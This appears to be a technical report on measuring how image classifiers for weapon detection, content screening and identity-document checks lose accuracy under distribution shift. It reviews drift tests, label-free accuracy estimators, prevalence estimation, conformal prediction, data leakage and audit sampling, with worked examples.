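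Reports of successful detections can leave it unclear whether a scanner or a camera found the weapon. Carder (2026), in *Can AI Technology Really Stop School Violence Before It Happens?*, credits an "AI detection system" in one district with identifying six real firearms. That count supports camera software only if cameras made the detections, and judging the software's reliability would also require the number of guns it missed.

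Beidi Dong, a criminologist at George Mason University, told Undark that firearm detection algorithms work well from a scientific standpoint, but that researchers don't yet know how well the algorithms work in real settings. The Maryland Center for School Safety reports that no definitive research shows weapon detection systems reduce incidents. Seven Maryland school systems said that safety had improved, and some mentioned a deterrent effect, but their answers covered metal detectors as well as cameras.

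### Flagged photographs and appeals

Content screening has a different kind of record because the people affected are usually account holders who can appeal. In 2022, The New York Times reported that Google had flagged photographs that parents had taken of their children for medical reasons. A classifier can correctly detect that a child is undressed and still contribute to a wrong outcome, because the image may not show why it was taken. A reviewer who sees only the image has the same problem, so the appeal has to consider the parents' explanation.

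The Post reports that students at a Kansas high school sued their district in September 2025 after a school monitoring tool wrongly flagged art projects as pornography. Whether this was a classifier error or a policy problem depends on the school's rules about nudity in art.

Platforms that publish figures on appeals and reversals provide many more cases than the news does, but these figures don't show what share of all removals were wrong. In an invented example, a platform removes 10,000 images, users appeal 500 of the removals, and the platform reverses 200. The reversal rate is 40%, but it covers only the appealed removals. Nobody has looked again at the other 9,500, so even if every appeal decision was right, the share of all removals that were wrong could be anywhere from 2% to 97%.

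The share of removals that were wrong is probably below 40%, since people who think a removal was wrong are more likely to appeal. But some of them won't know they can appeal, and others won't bother over one picture. Changes in the reversal rate are also ambiguous. The rate could rise because the classifier got worse, because the standard for granting appeals loosened, or because fewer people with weak cases appealed.

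### Misses leave fewer traces

None of the appeals concern prohibited images that the classifier let through, because whoever uploaded such an image has no reason to appeal. The platform learns of these mistakes only if someone else reports the image or a later check finds it.

Gun detection errors are recorded just as unevenly. A false alarm can bring police to a school in front of hundreds of witnesses, while a gun that the system misses may leave no record unless someone fires it or finds it another way. The larger number of reported false alarms therefore does not show that false alarms are more common than misses relative to the opportunities for each. Even if the gun at Antioch was in view, that single miss is weak evidence about recall, because a detector that finds 95% of visible guns still misses one in twenty.

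To calculate error rates, a district would need to record how much footage the software screened, how many flags it raised, what each flagged object turned out to be, and which guns appeared on camera without an alert. Missed guns are the hardest to record, though staff could search old footage whenever they found a gun by other means. Even where a district keeps these figures, outsiders may not get them. Maryland's law protects the information that schools provided for the state's review, and the Maryland Center for School Safety's interim report contains no alert counts.

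## How can shift be measured before the new images are labelled?

A school district that can't record the guns its software missed still has millions of unlabelled frames, and platforms and banks receive new images every day. Operators can use these to check whether the images have changed since the classifier was last tested, and whether its accuracy has fallen. Statistical tests detect changes in the images fairly well. Detecting a fall in accuracy is much harder, because every method depends on an assumption that unlabelled images can't confirm.

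### Have the images changed?

The simplest check compares basic statistics of the old and new images, such as brightness or sharpness. Qu and colleagues compared images this way and found that generated images were noisier than web photographs. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test measures the largest gap between the shares of old and new images that fall below the same value of a statistic. If 30% of the old images but 55% of the new ones are darker than some level, the gap is at least 25 percentage points. An operator who tests ten statistics has ten chances of a false alarm. The usual remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level for each test by ten.

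Basic statistics can miss changes in content, since a street and a kitchen may be equally bright. Researchers therefore also compare embeddings, the lists of numbers that a neural network computes to represent each picture. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is large when images resemble others from their own set more than they resemble images from the other set:

MMD² = average k(old, old′) + average k(new, new′) − 2 × average k(old, new)

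k(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖² / σ)

The averages are taken over pairs of different images. The similarity k is 1 for identical embeddings and close to 0 for distant ones, and σ sets how quickly it falls with distance. If the average similarity is 0.60 among old images, 0.56 among new ones and 0.50 between the two sets, MMD² is 0.60 + 0.56 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.16. To test whether this difference could be due to chance, the operator shuffles the "old" and "new" labels many times, recalculates MMD² each time, and counts how often it is at least as large as the original value.

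A domain classifier learns to tell old images from new ones. The operator trains it on half of each set and tests it on the rest. Suppose it gets 60% right on 1,000 held-out images, half old and half new. Guessing would score 50% on average, with a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000), or 1.6 percentage points. The result is about six standard errors above chance, so the images have almost certainly changed, but the test does not show whether the change does any harm.

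The domain classifier's accuracy is a poor measure of harm, which it can overstate or understate. If the new cameras print the date on each picture, it could score nearly 100% while the gun detector works as well as before. But if 1% of a bank's customers start submitting a new kind of forgery that the bank's detector always misses, even an ideal domain classifier could recognize only those images and would have to guess on the rest. It would score 50.5%, which is hard to distinguish from chance on 1,000 images.

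With enough images, even trivial differences become statistically significant. A score of 51% on a million images is 20 standard errors above chance. These calculations assume that the images are independent, but consecutive video frames are not, so footage from two ordinary weeks in the same corridor could look like a shift.

### How many images does a test need?

In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) compared such tests on handwritten digits and small photographs. They altered the new images in ten ways, for example by adding noise, rotating them or removing images of one class. The table shows how often three of the methods detected a change at the 5% significance level.

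| New images | Classifier's own outputs | MMD on compressed images | Domain classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19% | 20% | 1% |
| 100 | 47% | 43% | 21% |
| 1,000 | 70% | 61% | 51% |
| 10,000 | 79% | Not run | 67% |

The best method overall also required the least computation. It runs a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test for each class on the probabilities that the existing classifier already produces, so an operator could apply it to stored scores. These classifiers had ten classes, however, and a nudity classifier with a single score would give the test less information.

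The kind of change mattered as much as the number of images. With 1,000 images, this method detected strong rotation, movement and zoom 97% of the time. It detected the removal of images from one class only 40% of the time, and faint noise 10% of the time. Removing part of a class is a prevalence shift, much larger than the one a school would see if guns became twice as common.

Some of the detected shifts were harmless. In one test, the old images showed 100 objects from one side and the new images showed them from the other. The tests detected the difference, but the classifier's accuracy did not fall. They even detected a shift between the standard training and test sets of handwritten digits, where the sixes in the training set lean slightly further to the right.

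To tell harmful shifts from harmless ones, Rabanser and colleagues suggest labelling the images that the domain classifier is most confident are new, then checking the original classifier's accuracy on them. This required labelling 0.1% to 1% of the images. In a school, though, almost none of the selected frames would show a gun, so the labels could reveal new false alarms but hardly any missed guns.

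### Why unlabelled images can't settle whether accuracy fell

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that even an operator who knows everything about the old images and their labels, and everything about the new images except their labels, needs further assumptions to work out an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the new images. The operator can do so only if those assumptions leave just one possible rule linking the new images to labels, Q(Y|X).

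Policy shift is the clearest case, because accuracy can fall while the images and their scores stay the same. Comparing images cannot detect such a fall.

The limit also applies when the policy is fixed. In the running example, 10% of images are prohibited, recall is 90% and the false positive rate is 2%, so the classifier flags 10.8% of images with a precision of 83%. Suppose the flag rate doubles to 21.6%. At least three explanations fit:

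| Explanation | Truly prohibited | Precision | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged images of both kinds, right and wrong, doubled | 18.9% | 83% | 4.5% |
| Prohibited images became more common | 22.3% | 93% | 3.8% |
| New cameras made permitted images look prohibited | 10.0% | 42% | 13.6% |

An operator who sees only the flag rate can't tell which of these rows applies. More detail about the images may rule out the third, but Garg and colleagues show that the first two, covariate shift and prevalence shift, can produce exactly the same new images with different error rates.

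*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) measured how much error comes from assuming the wrong cause of a shift. The model it tested predicts which customers will leave a music streaming service. In one scenario, customers actually listened less. In another, a software fault recorded zero activity for half of them. Importance weighting, the correction for covariate shift described earlier, estimated the model's F1 score to within 0.01 in the first scenario but was off by 0.16 in the second, where assuming no change was off by only 0.09. A method that assumes a recording fault was off by 0.41 in the first scenario and 0.05 in the second. When both things happened at once, assuming no change was more accurate than either method.

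That experiment used tables of customer data, but camera images are ambiguous in the same way. Frames may be darker because a school has started filming at night, or because a setting has changed on a camera that still films the same daytime scene.

### Estimating accuracy from confidence

Average thresholded confidence (ATC), the method Garg and colleagues propose, assumes that the link between a classifier's confidence and its errors carries over in a particular way. It has three steps:

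1. Give each image a confidence score s(x), such as the probability of the classifier's preferred label.
2. On old labelled images, find the level t such that the share of images with s(x) < t equals the error rate.
3. On the new images, use the share with s(x) < t as the estimated error rate.

If a classifier gets 5% of the old images wrong, and 5% of them have a confidence below 0.7, then the threshold t is 0.7. If 12% of the new images fall below 0.7, the estimated accuracy is 88%. The new images below t need not be the ones the classifier gets wrong, as long as the share below t equals the share it gets wrong.

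On natural variations of ImageNet, the best version of ATC gave accuracy estimates that were off by 0.8 percentage points on average, compared with 6.0 for averaging the classifier's confidence. The same version was off by 7 to 18 points when familiar classes contained new subgroups, such as dog breeds that were missing from training. Identity cards from a new country are probably closer to this second case, because the class "genuine card" then contains a kind of card that was missing from the detector's training data.

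Garg and colleagues also tested ATC on detecting toxic online comments, a text task similar to content screening. Its accuracy estimates were off by about 7 points, and those of the next best method by about 11.

Later comparisons are less favourable to ATC. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested ATC and competing methods in 18 settings, and ATC's average error was about 8.5 points. On natural variations of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, ATC was off by at least 12 points, compared with about 3 in the original ATC paper. The 2026 tests included models from different stages of training, and ATC tends to do badly on weak models, which may explain much of the difference.

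Their own method, FRAP, combines CLIP's predictions with those of the classifier under test, measures how well the classifier agrees with the combination, and then sets a threshold as ATC does. Its average error was 6.5 points, barely better than the 6.7 of the best existing method. When the researchers replaced CLIP with random predictions, the error rose only to 8.1, still slightly below ATC's, so CLIP's knowledge contributed less than one might expect. On handwritten digits, FRAP's error was 12 points, compared with only 2 for averaging the classifier's confidence.

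No estimator is reliably the best. *ALSA* (2025) proposes a new one in two versions. On one re-collected set of CIFAR-10 photographs, the first version was off by 0.6 points and ATC by 4.6. On artificially distorted copies of the same photographs, ATC was off by 2.3 points and both versions of the new method by more than 4. An operator would have to know which kind of shift it faced to choose between them.

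These methods are even less useful for rare targets. If one frame in 10,000 shows a gun, a detector that misses every gun loses at most 0.01 percentage points of accuracy. Even ATC's 0.8-point error in estimating accuracy on ImageNet is 80 times as large. A school could use an estimate of overall accuracy to detect a large number of false alarms, but it would learn almost nothing about recall.

### Estimating accuracy from agreement

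Miller and colleagues needed labels for the new images to fit the straight line they found between accuracy on old and new images. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) showed how to fit it without them, by measuring how often two models give an image the same label, whether or not that label is correct. Where accuracy followed a line, agreement between pairs of neural networks followed nearly the same line.

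The method works as follows. The operator takes several models for the same task and measures how often each pair agrees on the old images and on the new ones. It converts these rates with the probit function Φ⁻¹ and fits a line with slope a and intercept b. It then applies the line to a model's known accuracy on the old images:

Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = a × Φ⁻¹(old accuracy) + b

If the line has a slope of 0.8 and an intercept of −0.2, a model that scored 95% on the old images would score about 87% on the new ones. A refined version, ALine-D, also uses each model's agreement with the others on the new images. The table gives its average error in percentage points and the R² of the agreement line.

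| New images | R² of agreement | ALine-D | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-collected small photographs (CIFAR-10.1) | 0.997 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| Re-collected ImageNet photographs | 0.993 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| Satellite images (fMoW) | 0.995 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| Wildlife cameras | 0.424 | 5.0 | 12.1 |
| Tissue slides from a new hospital | 0.226 | 5.5 | 11.9 |

ALine-D's main advantage is that an operator can check, without any labels, whether the pairs of models follow a line. In the last two rows they do not, which is a reason to distrust the estimate. ATC has no such check. On the wildlife cameras, both methods did worse than averaging the models' confidence, which was off by 4.5 points.

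The warning may not always work, because the link between agreement and accuracy has been observed but not proved. Models that share a shortcut can agree and all be wrong. The reversed accuracy line that Sanyal and colleagues reported also appeared on satellite images with noisy labels, though not when training stopped before the models had memorized the noise. If agreement between such models on the new images still rose with their agreement on the original images, the agreement line would look sound even though the accuracy estimate was wrong.

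The operator also needs at least three models. A vendor can use copies saved at different stages of a single training run. Baek and colleagues did this and got an average estimation error of 2.2 points on CIFAR-10.1 and 3.6 on re-collected ImageNet photographs. A school that rents one commercial detector has no access to such copies. Nearly all of its frames also show no gun, so the models' outputs would match on almost every frame whether or not they could detect one.

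### Estimating how much is prohibited

An operator that can't measure accuracy may still want to know how much prohibited material it receives. Flags come from two sources, prohibited images that the classifier catches and permitted images that it flags by mistake:

flag rate = prevalence × recall + (1 − prevalence) × false positive rate

Rearranging gives

prevalence = (flag rate − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate)

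With a flag rate of 3%, a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 2%, the prevalence is (0.03 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02), or about 1.1%. Using the flag rate as the prevalence would overstate it almost threefold.

The correction is valid under pure prevalence shift, when recall and the false positive rate are the same as in the last test. Suppose the true prevalence stays at 1.1% but a change in the images cuts recall from 90% to 45%. The flag rate falls to about 2.5%, and the formula, which still uses 90%, gives a prevalence of about 0.6%. The platform would wrongly report that prohibited content had halved.

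The estimate is even more sensitive to the false positive rate. If the flag rate is 3% and the false positive rate has risen from 2% to 2.5%, the true prevalence is 0.6% rather than 1.1%. Even without any shift, if the operator measured the 2% false positive rate on 10,000 permitted images, sampling error means the prevalence could be anywhere from about 0.8% to 1.4%.

Research on misuse classifiers has also applied these ideas most clearly to estimating prevalence. *Uncertainty Estimation For Community Standards Violation In Online Social Networks* (2020) describes classifiers that score content separately for each group of policies. The social network removes the most obvious violations and uses the scores of the remaining items to estimate how many violations are left. Raw scores are good enough for removal but not for this estimate, so the method recalibrates them on recent labelled items.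 Those items may include no examples of rare violations.

Estimating prevalence in this way is called *quantification*. According to *Quantifying Feature Importance for Online Content Moderation* (2025), researchers have tested most quantification methods under prevalence shift, but have paid much less attention to covariate shift and changes to the labelling rule. A platform faces both of these less-studied shifts if it changes its policy while its users adopt a new image generator.

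Labelling a random sample avoids relying on old error rates. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes a system that does this every day, using a large language model instead of human labellers, and alerts staff when the weekly change is unusually large. The system's prevalence estimates correlated only weakly with confirmed user reports, which suggests that a platform can't use reports instead of sampling. But the language model is itself a classifier, so the estimates still become unreliable if its error rates change.

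### Finding unfamiliar images one at a time

The methods so far describe a whole batch of images. Out-of-distribution detection instead scores how unfamiliar each image is, so an operator could send the most unfamiliar ones to a human reviewer. The simplest score is the probability the classifier assigns to its top label, where a low value suggests an unfamiliar image. Other scores measure how far an image's embedding lies from those of the training images.

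*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) compared many such scores on standard collections of small photographs. Simple probability scores were best at finding misclassified images, but the best score for finding unfamiliar images depended on the model and the size of the shift. In older convolutional networks, scores based on the gap between the leading classes did best on slightly unfamiliar images, and scores based on the position of the embedding became more competitive as the images became less familiar. In vision transformers, the best scores were mostly those that measure how badly a simplified version of the embedding reproduces the original.

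This is awkward for an operator who doesn't know what the next shift will be. The researchers tried to predict a shortlist of good scores from measurements of the trained model alone, such as how tightly the embeddings of each class cluster together. When they moved from one type of network to another, the gap between the best score on the shortlist and the ideal choice was 55% to 80% smaller than the gap for the strongest single score. But someone still has to choose from the shortlist, and the test covered everyday objects, not documents or weapons.

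A classifier can also be right about an unfamiliar image. After a school installs infrared cameras, every frame may look unfamiliar, including those the detector classifies correctly, and no reviewer could check them all. A well-made forgery can be misclassified and still look familiar, because it closely resembles the genuine cards in the training data. In document checks, these scores are therefore more likely to pick out a new country's cards than a good forgery of a familiar card.

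### What conformal prediction can guarantee

Conformal prediction replaces a single verdict with a set of labels that contains the correct one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. For a misuse classifier, the set may be "prohibited", "permitted" or both, and the operator can send images with both labels to a reviewer. The method gives each of n labelled calibration images a score E for how badly its correct label fits the classifier's output. With an allowed error rate α, the cut-off is

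q = the ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉-th smallest calibration score

and the set for a new image contains every label whose score is at most q. With 99 calibration images and α = 10%, q is the 90th smallest score. The guarantee holds for any classifier, however poor, but only if the calibration images come from the same population as the new ones. Old calibration images lose it under an unknown shift.

In *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift*, Zhou, Fathony and colleagues (2026) restore the guarantee with a small labelled sample from the new population. They use part of the sample to train an "audit model" that predicts where the old classifier is likely to be wrong, and the rest to set the cut-off. They report that this covers the harder images substantially better than existing methods, without any assumption about the kind of shift. However, the operator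 still needs labels for some of the new images.

The basic guarantee is also an average over all images. If 1% of a bank's applications contain a forged card, sets that contain only "genuine" are correct 99% of the time and miss every forgery. The operator can guarantee a rate for prohibited images by calibrating on those images alone, but 99% coverage then requires at least 99 of them. With fewer, the cut-off becomes infinite and every set has to include "prohibited". A school could not obtain that many. A bank could make enough copies of cards, but the guarantee would cover only forgeries like those copies.

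## Which evaluation designs reveal the gaps, and which hide them?

Operators and researchers can't tell from unlabelled images alone whether accuracy has fallen, so they also need to test classifiers on labelled images. How much of any drop these tests reveal depends mostly on where the images come from.

| Design | What it can reveal | What it can miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random split | Errors on more images like the training images | Any loss on new sources | Almost none |
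| Split by video, camera, person or document | Memorized scenes, faces and cards | Differences from places outside the collection | Records of where each image came from |
| Leave one source out | Loss on an unfamiliar collection | Which difference caused the loss | Several separate collections, repeated training |
| Later-in-time test | Loss from new objects, styles and forgeries | Changes after the test | Dated images, fresh labels |
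| Sequestered operational set | Performance on real images that developers can't tune to | Conditions absent from the set | Secure hosting, labelling, renewal |
| Paired images differing in one feature | The effect of that feature | The total loss in use | Staging or careful editing |
| Silent running on live traffic | False alarms at the real site | Most missed targets | Weeks of staff review |
| Labelled sample of live traffic | Precision, prevalence and a rough recall | Rare failures, unless the sample is huge | Thousands of reviews |

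### How near-duplicates leak across a random split

In a random split, the developer shuffles all the images and sets some aside for testing. With video, this leaves a close copy of nearly every test frame in the training set. Suppose a developer takes one frame every two seconds and puts a random 70% of them into training. Each test frame has two neighbours, and the chance that at least one is in the training set is 1 − 0.3² = 91%. A detector can then score well by recognising a room that also appeared in its training frames.

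*On the Evaluation Protocol of Gesture Recognition for UAV-based Rescue Operation* (2026) describes test accuracy that stays above training accuracy throughout training as a warning sign of this problem. Some training techniques can cause this gap temporarily, but it is suspicious if the gap never closes.

Photographs can also end up in both training and test sets, because websites copy, crop and recompress them. *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (Ramos, Ramos and Garcia, 2025) compared CLIP embeddings across seven popular image collections and found images shared between the training and test parts of every collection, at rates of up to 10%. The search was strict and caught only 16% of cropped, rotated or recoloured copies, so the true rates may be higher.

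Lobandi, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *E-Waste-Bench*, measured how much leakage can raise a score. They grouped near-duplicates among photographs of data-centre hardware and defined

leakage rate = share of test images with a near-duplicate in the training set

A random split of their images would have a leakage rate of 75%. Putting the near-duplicates of test images back into training raised accuracy by 3.0 percentage points when a model had labelled the test images, but by less than 0.1 when people had. A likely reason is that the labelling model makes the same mistake on both copies, so a classifier that memorizes the mistake is marked correct for repeating it. Models also labelled many of the newer guardrail datasets.

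The small effect under human labels may not apply to fixed cameras, where every frame shares a background. Fergus (2026), in *Standing on Open Shoulders*, cites a study of Canadian wildlife cameras in which the best model was 95.6% accurate at its training locations and 68.7% at new ones. *Improving Image Data Leakage Detection in Automotive Software* (2024) reports that adding 10–20% leakage to a clean split of driving images considerably improved a model's performance.

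The remedy is to keep each group of related images entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set. For a gun detector, the group is the video or, better, the camera. For a document checker, it is the card and its owner, so every photograph, copy and edit of one card belongs in the same set. Developers who no longer know where their images came from can group them by similarity, but an early version of Lobandi and colleagues' grouping mistakenly merged 76,558 product shots on white backgrounds into one group.

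Images from the same contributor resemble one another, so they also provide less evidence than the same number of independent images. Fergus compared wildlife classifiers on 20,212 images, and one beat another by 91.4% to 88.8%. That difference would be almost nine standard errors if the images were independent, but it was not statistically significant when he resampled whole contributors.

### A case of matching scores

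*A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance* infers that its weapon detector generalizes well from its similar average precision on the validation images (0.947) and test images (0.943). The images came from two public collections, merged with their original training, validation and test splits intact.

The larger collection is Omiotek's *Dangerous Items Dataset for 5-Class Object Detection (YOLO annotation)* (2025), which supplied 1,272 of the 2,191 test images. The accompanying paper, *Effectiveness of Modern Models Belonging to the YOLO and Vision Transformer Architectures* (2025), explains how Omiotek made it:

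1. He filmed weapons at the entrance to one room with a webcam and kept every 30th frame, or one every two seconds.
2. He added rotated, shifted, blurred and brightened copies, which brought this part to 4,000 images.
3. He added 4,478 images from public sources.
4. He then divided all 8,478 images at random, with 70% for training.

Neighbouring frames, and altered copies of the same frame, could therefore end up in both the training and test sets. If a frame had three altered copies, a test image from that group of four would have about a 97% chance of having at least one of the other three in the training set. The random division should have put about 600 of the webcam images into the test set, so roughly 27% of the surveillance paper's test images probably show a single doorway that was also in the training images.

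The other collection contains frames from YouTube and surveillance videos, according to Dataset Ninja's *OD-WeaponDetection*. Numbered file names suggest that some videos supplied many frames. Its creators divided it into 5,002 training images and 857 test images. The surveillance paper's version has three parts of different sizes, so someone divided it again, and it is unclear whether they kept all frames from each video in the same part.

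None of this shows how much too high the 0.943 is. But random samples from one pool should score about the same whether the detector has learned what guns look like or memorized a doorway, so the matching scores can't distinguish between the two.

The same paper tested its action recognizer, which looks for fights and vandalism, on an outside collection, but did not test its weapon detector this way. The action recognizer's accuracy was 94.3% on the validation clips and 86.7% on 150 clips of real surveillance footage. The two tests used different rules to turn model outputs into classifications, so the comparison is only approximate.

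### Testing on another source or a later period

*Foundation Models for Face Presentation Attack Detection* (Lorenz, George and Marcel, 2026) tested models that detect printed photographs and replayed videos of faces, a task similar to document checking. It trained each model on one of four collections, then tested it on all four. The table gives the average of two error rates, the share of attacks accepted as genuine (APCER) and the share of genuine faces rejected as attacks (BPCER). Guessing would score 50%.

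| Model | Same collection | Different collection |
|---|---|---|
| InternViT-6B | 1.6% | 32.0% |
| DeepPixBiS, a specialist detector | 3.4% | 43.1% |
| DINOv3, giant | 5.7% | 41.8% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 12.6% | 31.6% |

Of these four, CLIP did worst on familiar collections and best on unfamiliar ones, so a buyer who relied on the familiar test would have rejected it.

Developers usually train on all the data they have, so a fairer design leaves one source out of training. With four collections, they train on three and test on the fourth, then repeat until each has served as the test set. They should report the four results separately, because the ID cards a bank receives may resemble only one of the collections.

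The sources also must not share images. In nine public e-waste collections, Lobandi and colleagues found that 49% of the unique images had a near-duplicate in another collection, mostly because three collections were versions or re-uploads of each other. Large pretrained models may also have been trained on the test images. Ramos and colleagues found images from every benchmark they checked in the web collections that developers use for pretraining. Fergus found 1,039 of his 21,640 candidate test images in his training archive and removed every sequence that contained any of them.

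*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2021) tests models on ten datasets with natural shifts, such as new hospitals, cameras, countries and groups of people. Models with standard training did substantially worse under the shift in all ten. On wildlife cameras, the F1 score averaged over species was 47.0% at familiar locations and 31.0% at new ones. Accuracy on tissue slides fell from 93.2% to 70.3% at a new hospital. In classifying toxic comments, the task nearest to content screening, accuracy was 92.2% overall but 56.0% on the worst group. Methods designed to cope with shift did not consistently beat standard training.

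Later work has raised scores more than it has closed the gaps. In *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2023), Goyal and colleagues adapted a large CLIP model to the wildlife images and reached an F1 of about 46% at new locations and about 60% at familiar ones, so the gap shrank only from 16 points to 14. An extension of *WILDS* by Sagawa, Koh and colleagues added unlabelled images from the new settings, but most methods that used them did no better than standard training. Starting from a better model seems to improve results more dependably. When Fergus repeated his training recipe with a newer base model and no new data, accuracy on his outside test images rose from 88.8% to 90.6%.

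A later-in-time test trains a classifier on images up to some date and tests it on later ones, as happens in real use. *Measuring Duplication, Leakage, and Rendering Dependence in Malware-as-Image Benchmarks* (2026) did this with classifiers that identify malicious programs from pictures of their code. Accuracy was 45.4% with a random split and 20.6% on later programs. The later programs also had fewer near-duplicates in the training data (2.3% against about 18%), so the drop combines the effects of newer programs and fewer near-duplicates. A random split with the near-duplicates removed would help separate the two.

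### Sequestered images, pairs and silent running

Keeping test images secret, as the identity-card competitions do, stops developers from tuning their systems to them. The images can still be unrepresentative of real deployment photographs, for example if they show staged gun scenes. Each score returned to developers also reveals a little about the images, so organisers should limit submissions and replace the set from time to time.

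Paired images measure the effect of one feature, such as the background, and they need fewer pictures than a comparison of two unrelated sets. Suppose testers paste pictures of 500 guns into both a street scene and a kitchen scene. The detector finds 40 guns only in the street and 10 only in the kitchen, and its result is the same in both places for the other 450. Recall is 30/500, or 6 percentage points, lower in the kitchen, with a standard error of about 1.4 points. With 500 different guns in each setting and recall of around 80%, the standard error would be about 2.5 points.

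In silent running, the software processes live images but nobody acts on its verdicts, so a school can count false alarms on its own cameras before any alert reaches the police. But even if 100 cameras raise no false alarm in a 14-day trial, the true rate could still be about 3 per 1,400 camera-days, or 15 a day across 7,000 cameras. A trial in September also doesn't test how the software handles winter coats. To measure misses, the school would have to stage scenes with a replica weapon while the building is empty.

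### Why the threshold comes before the test

A tester who chooses the threshold after seeing the test labels can hide part of the loss. In the earlier example where every score rose by 0.5, a tester who picked a new threshold using the new labels would still report a false positive rate of 1.0%, while an operator who kept the old threshold would get 3.4%.

Lorenz and colleagues avoided this by setting the threshold on separate development images and keeping it for the test. Under this rule, DeepPixBiS made no errors on one collection it was trained on, but its average error on the other three was 47% to 61%. At 61%, it must have rejected a larger share of genuine faces than of attacks.

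Choosing a model also requires images separate from the test set. Omiotek trained 27 detectors, used their test results to pick the best, and reported that detector's results on the same images. With 1,272 test images, this probably inflates the results only slightly, but the inflation grows with more candidates or fewer images.

The equal error rate (EER) always uses a threshold chosen from the test labels. It can also flatter a system that has to run at a stricter setting, because it says little about the attacks that look most genuine. In this invented example, a higher score means a more suspicious card, and the genuine cards' scores follow a normal curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1:

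| Detector | Scores of attacks | EER | Genuine cards rejected at 1% APCER |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Mean 3.29, standard deviation 1 | 5% | 17% |
| B | Mean 4.94, standard deviation 2 | 5% | 39% |

Detector B gives most attacks very high scores but gives a few very low scores. To catch those few, the bank has to lower the threshold so far that it rejects more than twice as many honest customers as with Detector A.

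### Slices and the worst slice

A slice is a group of test images that share a property, such as a camera, a country or a kind of content. Lobandi and colleagues' classifier was 64.3% accurate overall but 42.1% accurate on the slice of photographs from marketplaces and auctions, which they consider closest to hardware leaving service.

For gun detectors, useful slices include distance, darkness, weapon type and camera. For document checks, they include country, phone and type of attack. For content screening, they include the image's source and style, and the apparent gender and skin tone of the people in it. An evaluation needs to report separate false positive and false negative rates for each slice at the fixed threshold.

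The worst slice's accuracy should also be reported with its sample size, because the lowest score can be low by chance. If a classifier is truly 90% accurate on each of 20 slices of 100 images each, the lowest of the 20 scores will typically be about 84%. Testers can guard against mistaking chance for a real gap by naming the slices in advance or by checking the worst one again on new images.

Named slices cover only the failures that someone thought of. Slice discovery software looks for other failures by grouping images that have similar embeddings and a high error rate. Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022) tested their method, *Domino*, on 1,235 cases they built with a known failing slice. It found the slice in 36% of them, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. *Domino* also describes each slice in words, and it gave the slice's exact name in 35% of the cases.

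People then have to work out what the images in a group have in common. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, showed 15 users groups from two such tools and asked them where an object detector was failing. Users did somewhat better with the tools than with a simple baseline, but still had difficulty forming correct explanations. Slice discovery therefore gives ideas to test, and finding nothing is weak evidence that nothing is wrong. It also can't find a failure on a kind of image that is missing from the test set.

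### Auditing a sample of live traffic

Evaluators who test a classifier on a random sample of live images don't have to ask whether the test set resembles deployment. Suppose a platform receives 1,000,000 images and its classifier flags 10,000. Reviewers check a random 1,000 of the flagged images and find that 80 are prohibited. They then check a random 10,000 of the 990,000 unflagged images and find that 2 are prohibited.

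- Precision is 80/1,000, or 8%, so the flags contain about 800 prohibited images.
- The miss rate among unflagged images is 2/10,000, so the classifier missed about 990,000 × 0.0002 = 198.
- Recall is about 800/(800 + 198), or 80%.

The recall figure depends on only two images. If a sample contains two misses, the 95% interval for the expected number runs from 0.24 to 7.22. That scales up to 24 to 715 misses across all the unflagged images, so recall could be from 53% to 97%. The 800 is uncertain too, but that affects recall much less.

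Reviewers' mistakes matter more. If one of the two images were permitted, the estimate would rise from 80% to 89%, so a second reviewer should check every apparent miss. At ten seconds an image, the audit would take about 31 hours of work.

Sampling by score band makes better use of that time, because most misses probably have scores just below the threshold. Suppose the platform decides beforehand to treat the 5,000 highest-scoring unflagged images as a separate band. A random sample of 10,000 unflagged images would include about 50 from this band, and suppose both misses are among them. Reviewers then check the rest of the band and find 170 prohibited images in total. The remaining 9,950 reviews found none among the other 985,000 images, so those contain at most about 365 at the same confidence level.

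| Audit of unflagged images | Reviews | 95% interval for recall |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 10,000 | 53% to 97% |
| Larger random sample, with 3 misses | 15,000 | 58% to 95% |
| Random sample plus the whole top band | about 15,000 | 60% to 82% |

For the same number of reviews, the interval is about 22 points wide instead of 37, and nearly all of the improvement is at the upper end. The lower end still depends on prohibited images that the classifier scores very low, which might happen with a new kind of forgery or image style. Ruling these out requires reviewing more low-scoring images, unless another signal, such as user reports or a different classifier, helps to find them.

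This audit would not work for guns in schools. If one frame in a million shows a gun, a random sample of 10,000 frames will almost certainly contain none.

### Testing without holding the images

The law prevents outsiders from collecting a test set for some of this content. Possessing images of child sexual abuse is a crime in the United States and many other countries, and US federal law has no general exception for research. EU privacy law restricts how long a company may keep customers' identity documents and whether it may reuse them for another purpose. School footage shows children who have usually not agreed to appear in a dataset.

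Outsiders can instead send the classifier to a police force, bank or platform that lawfully holds the images. The holder runs it and returns only counts of correct and incorrect verdicts. The outsiders should fix the threshold, the slices and the sampling plan beforehand, so that the holder can't choose a favourable subset. They still depend on the holder's labels, but they can partly check these by mixing in lawful images whose correct labels they already know and seeing how the holder's reviewers label them.

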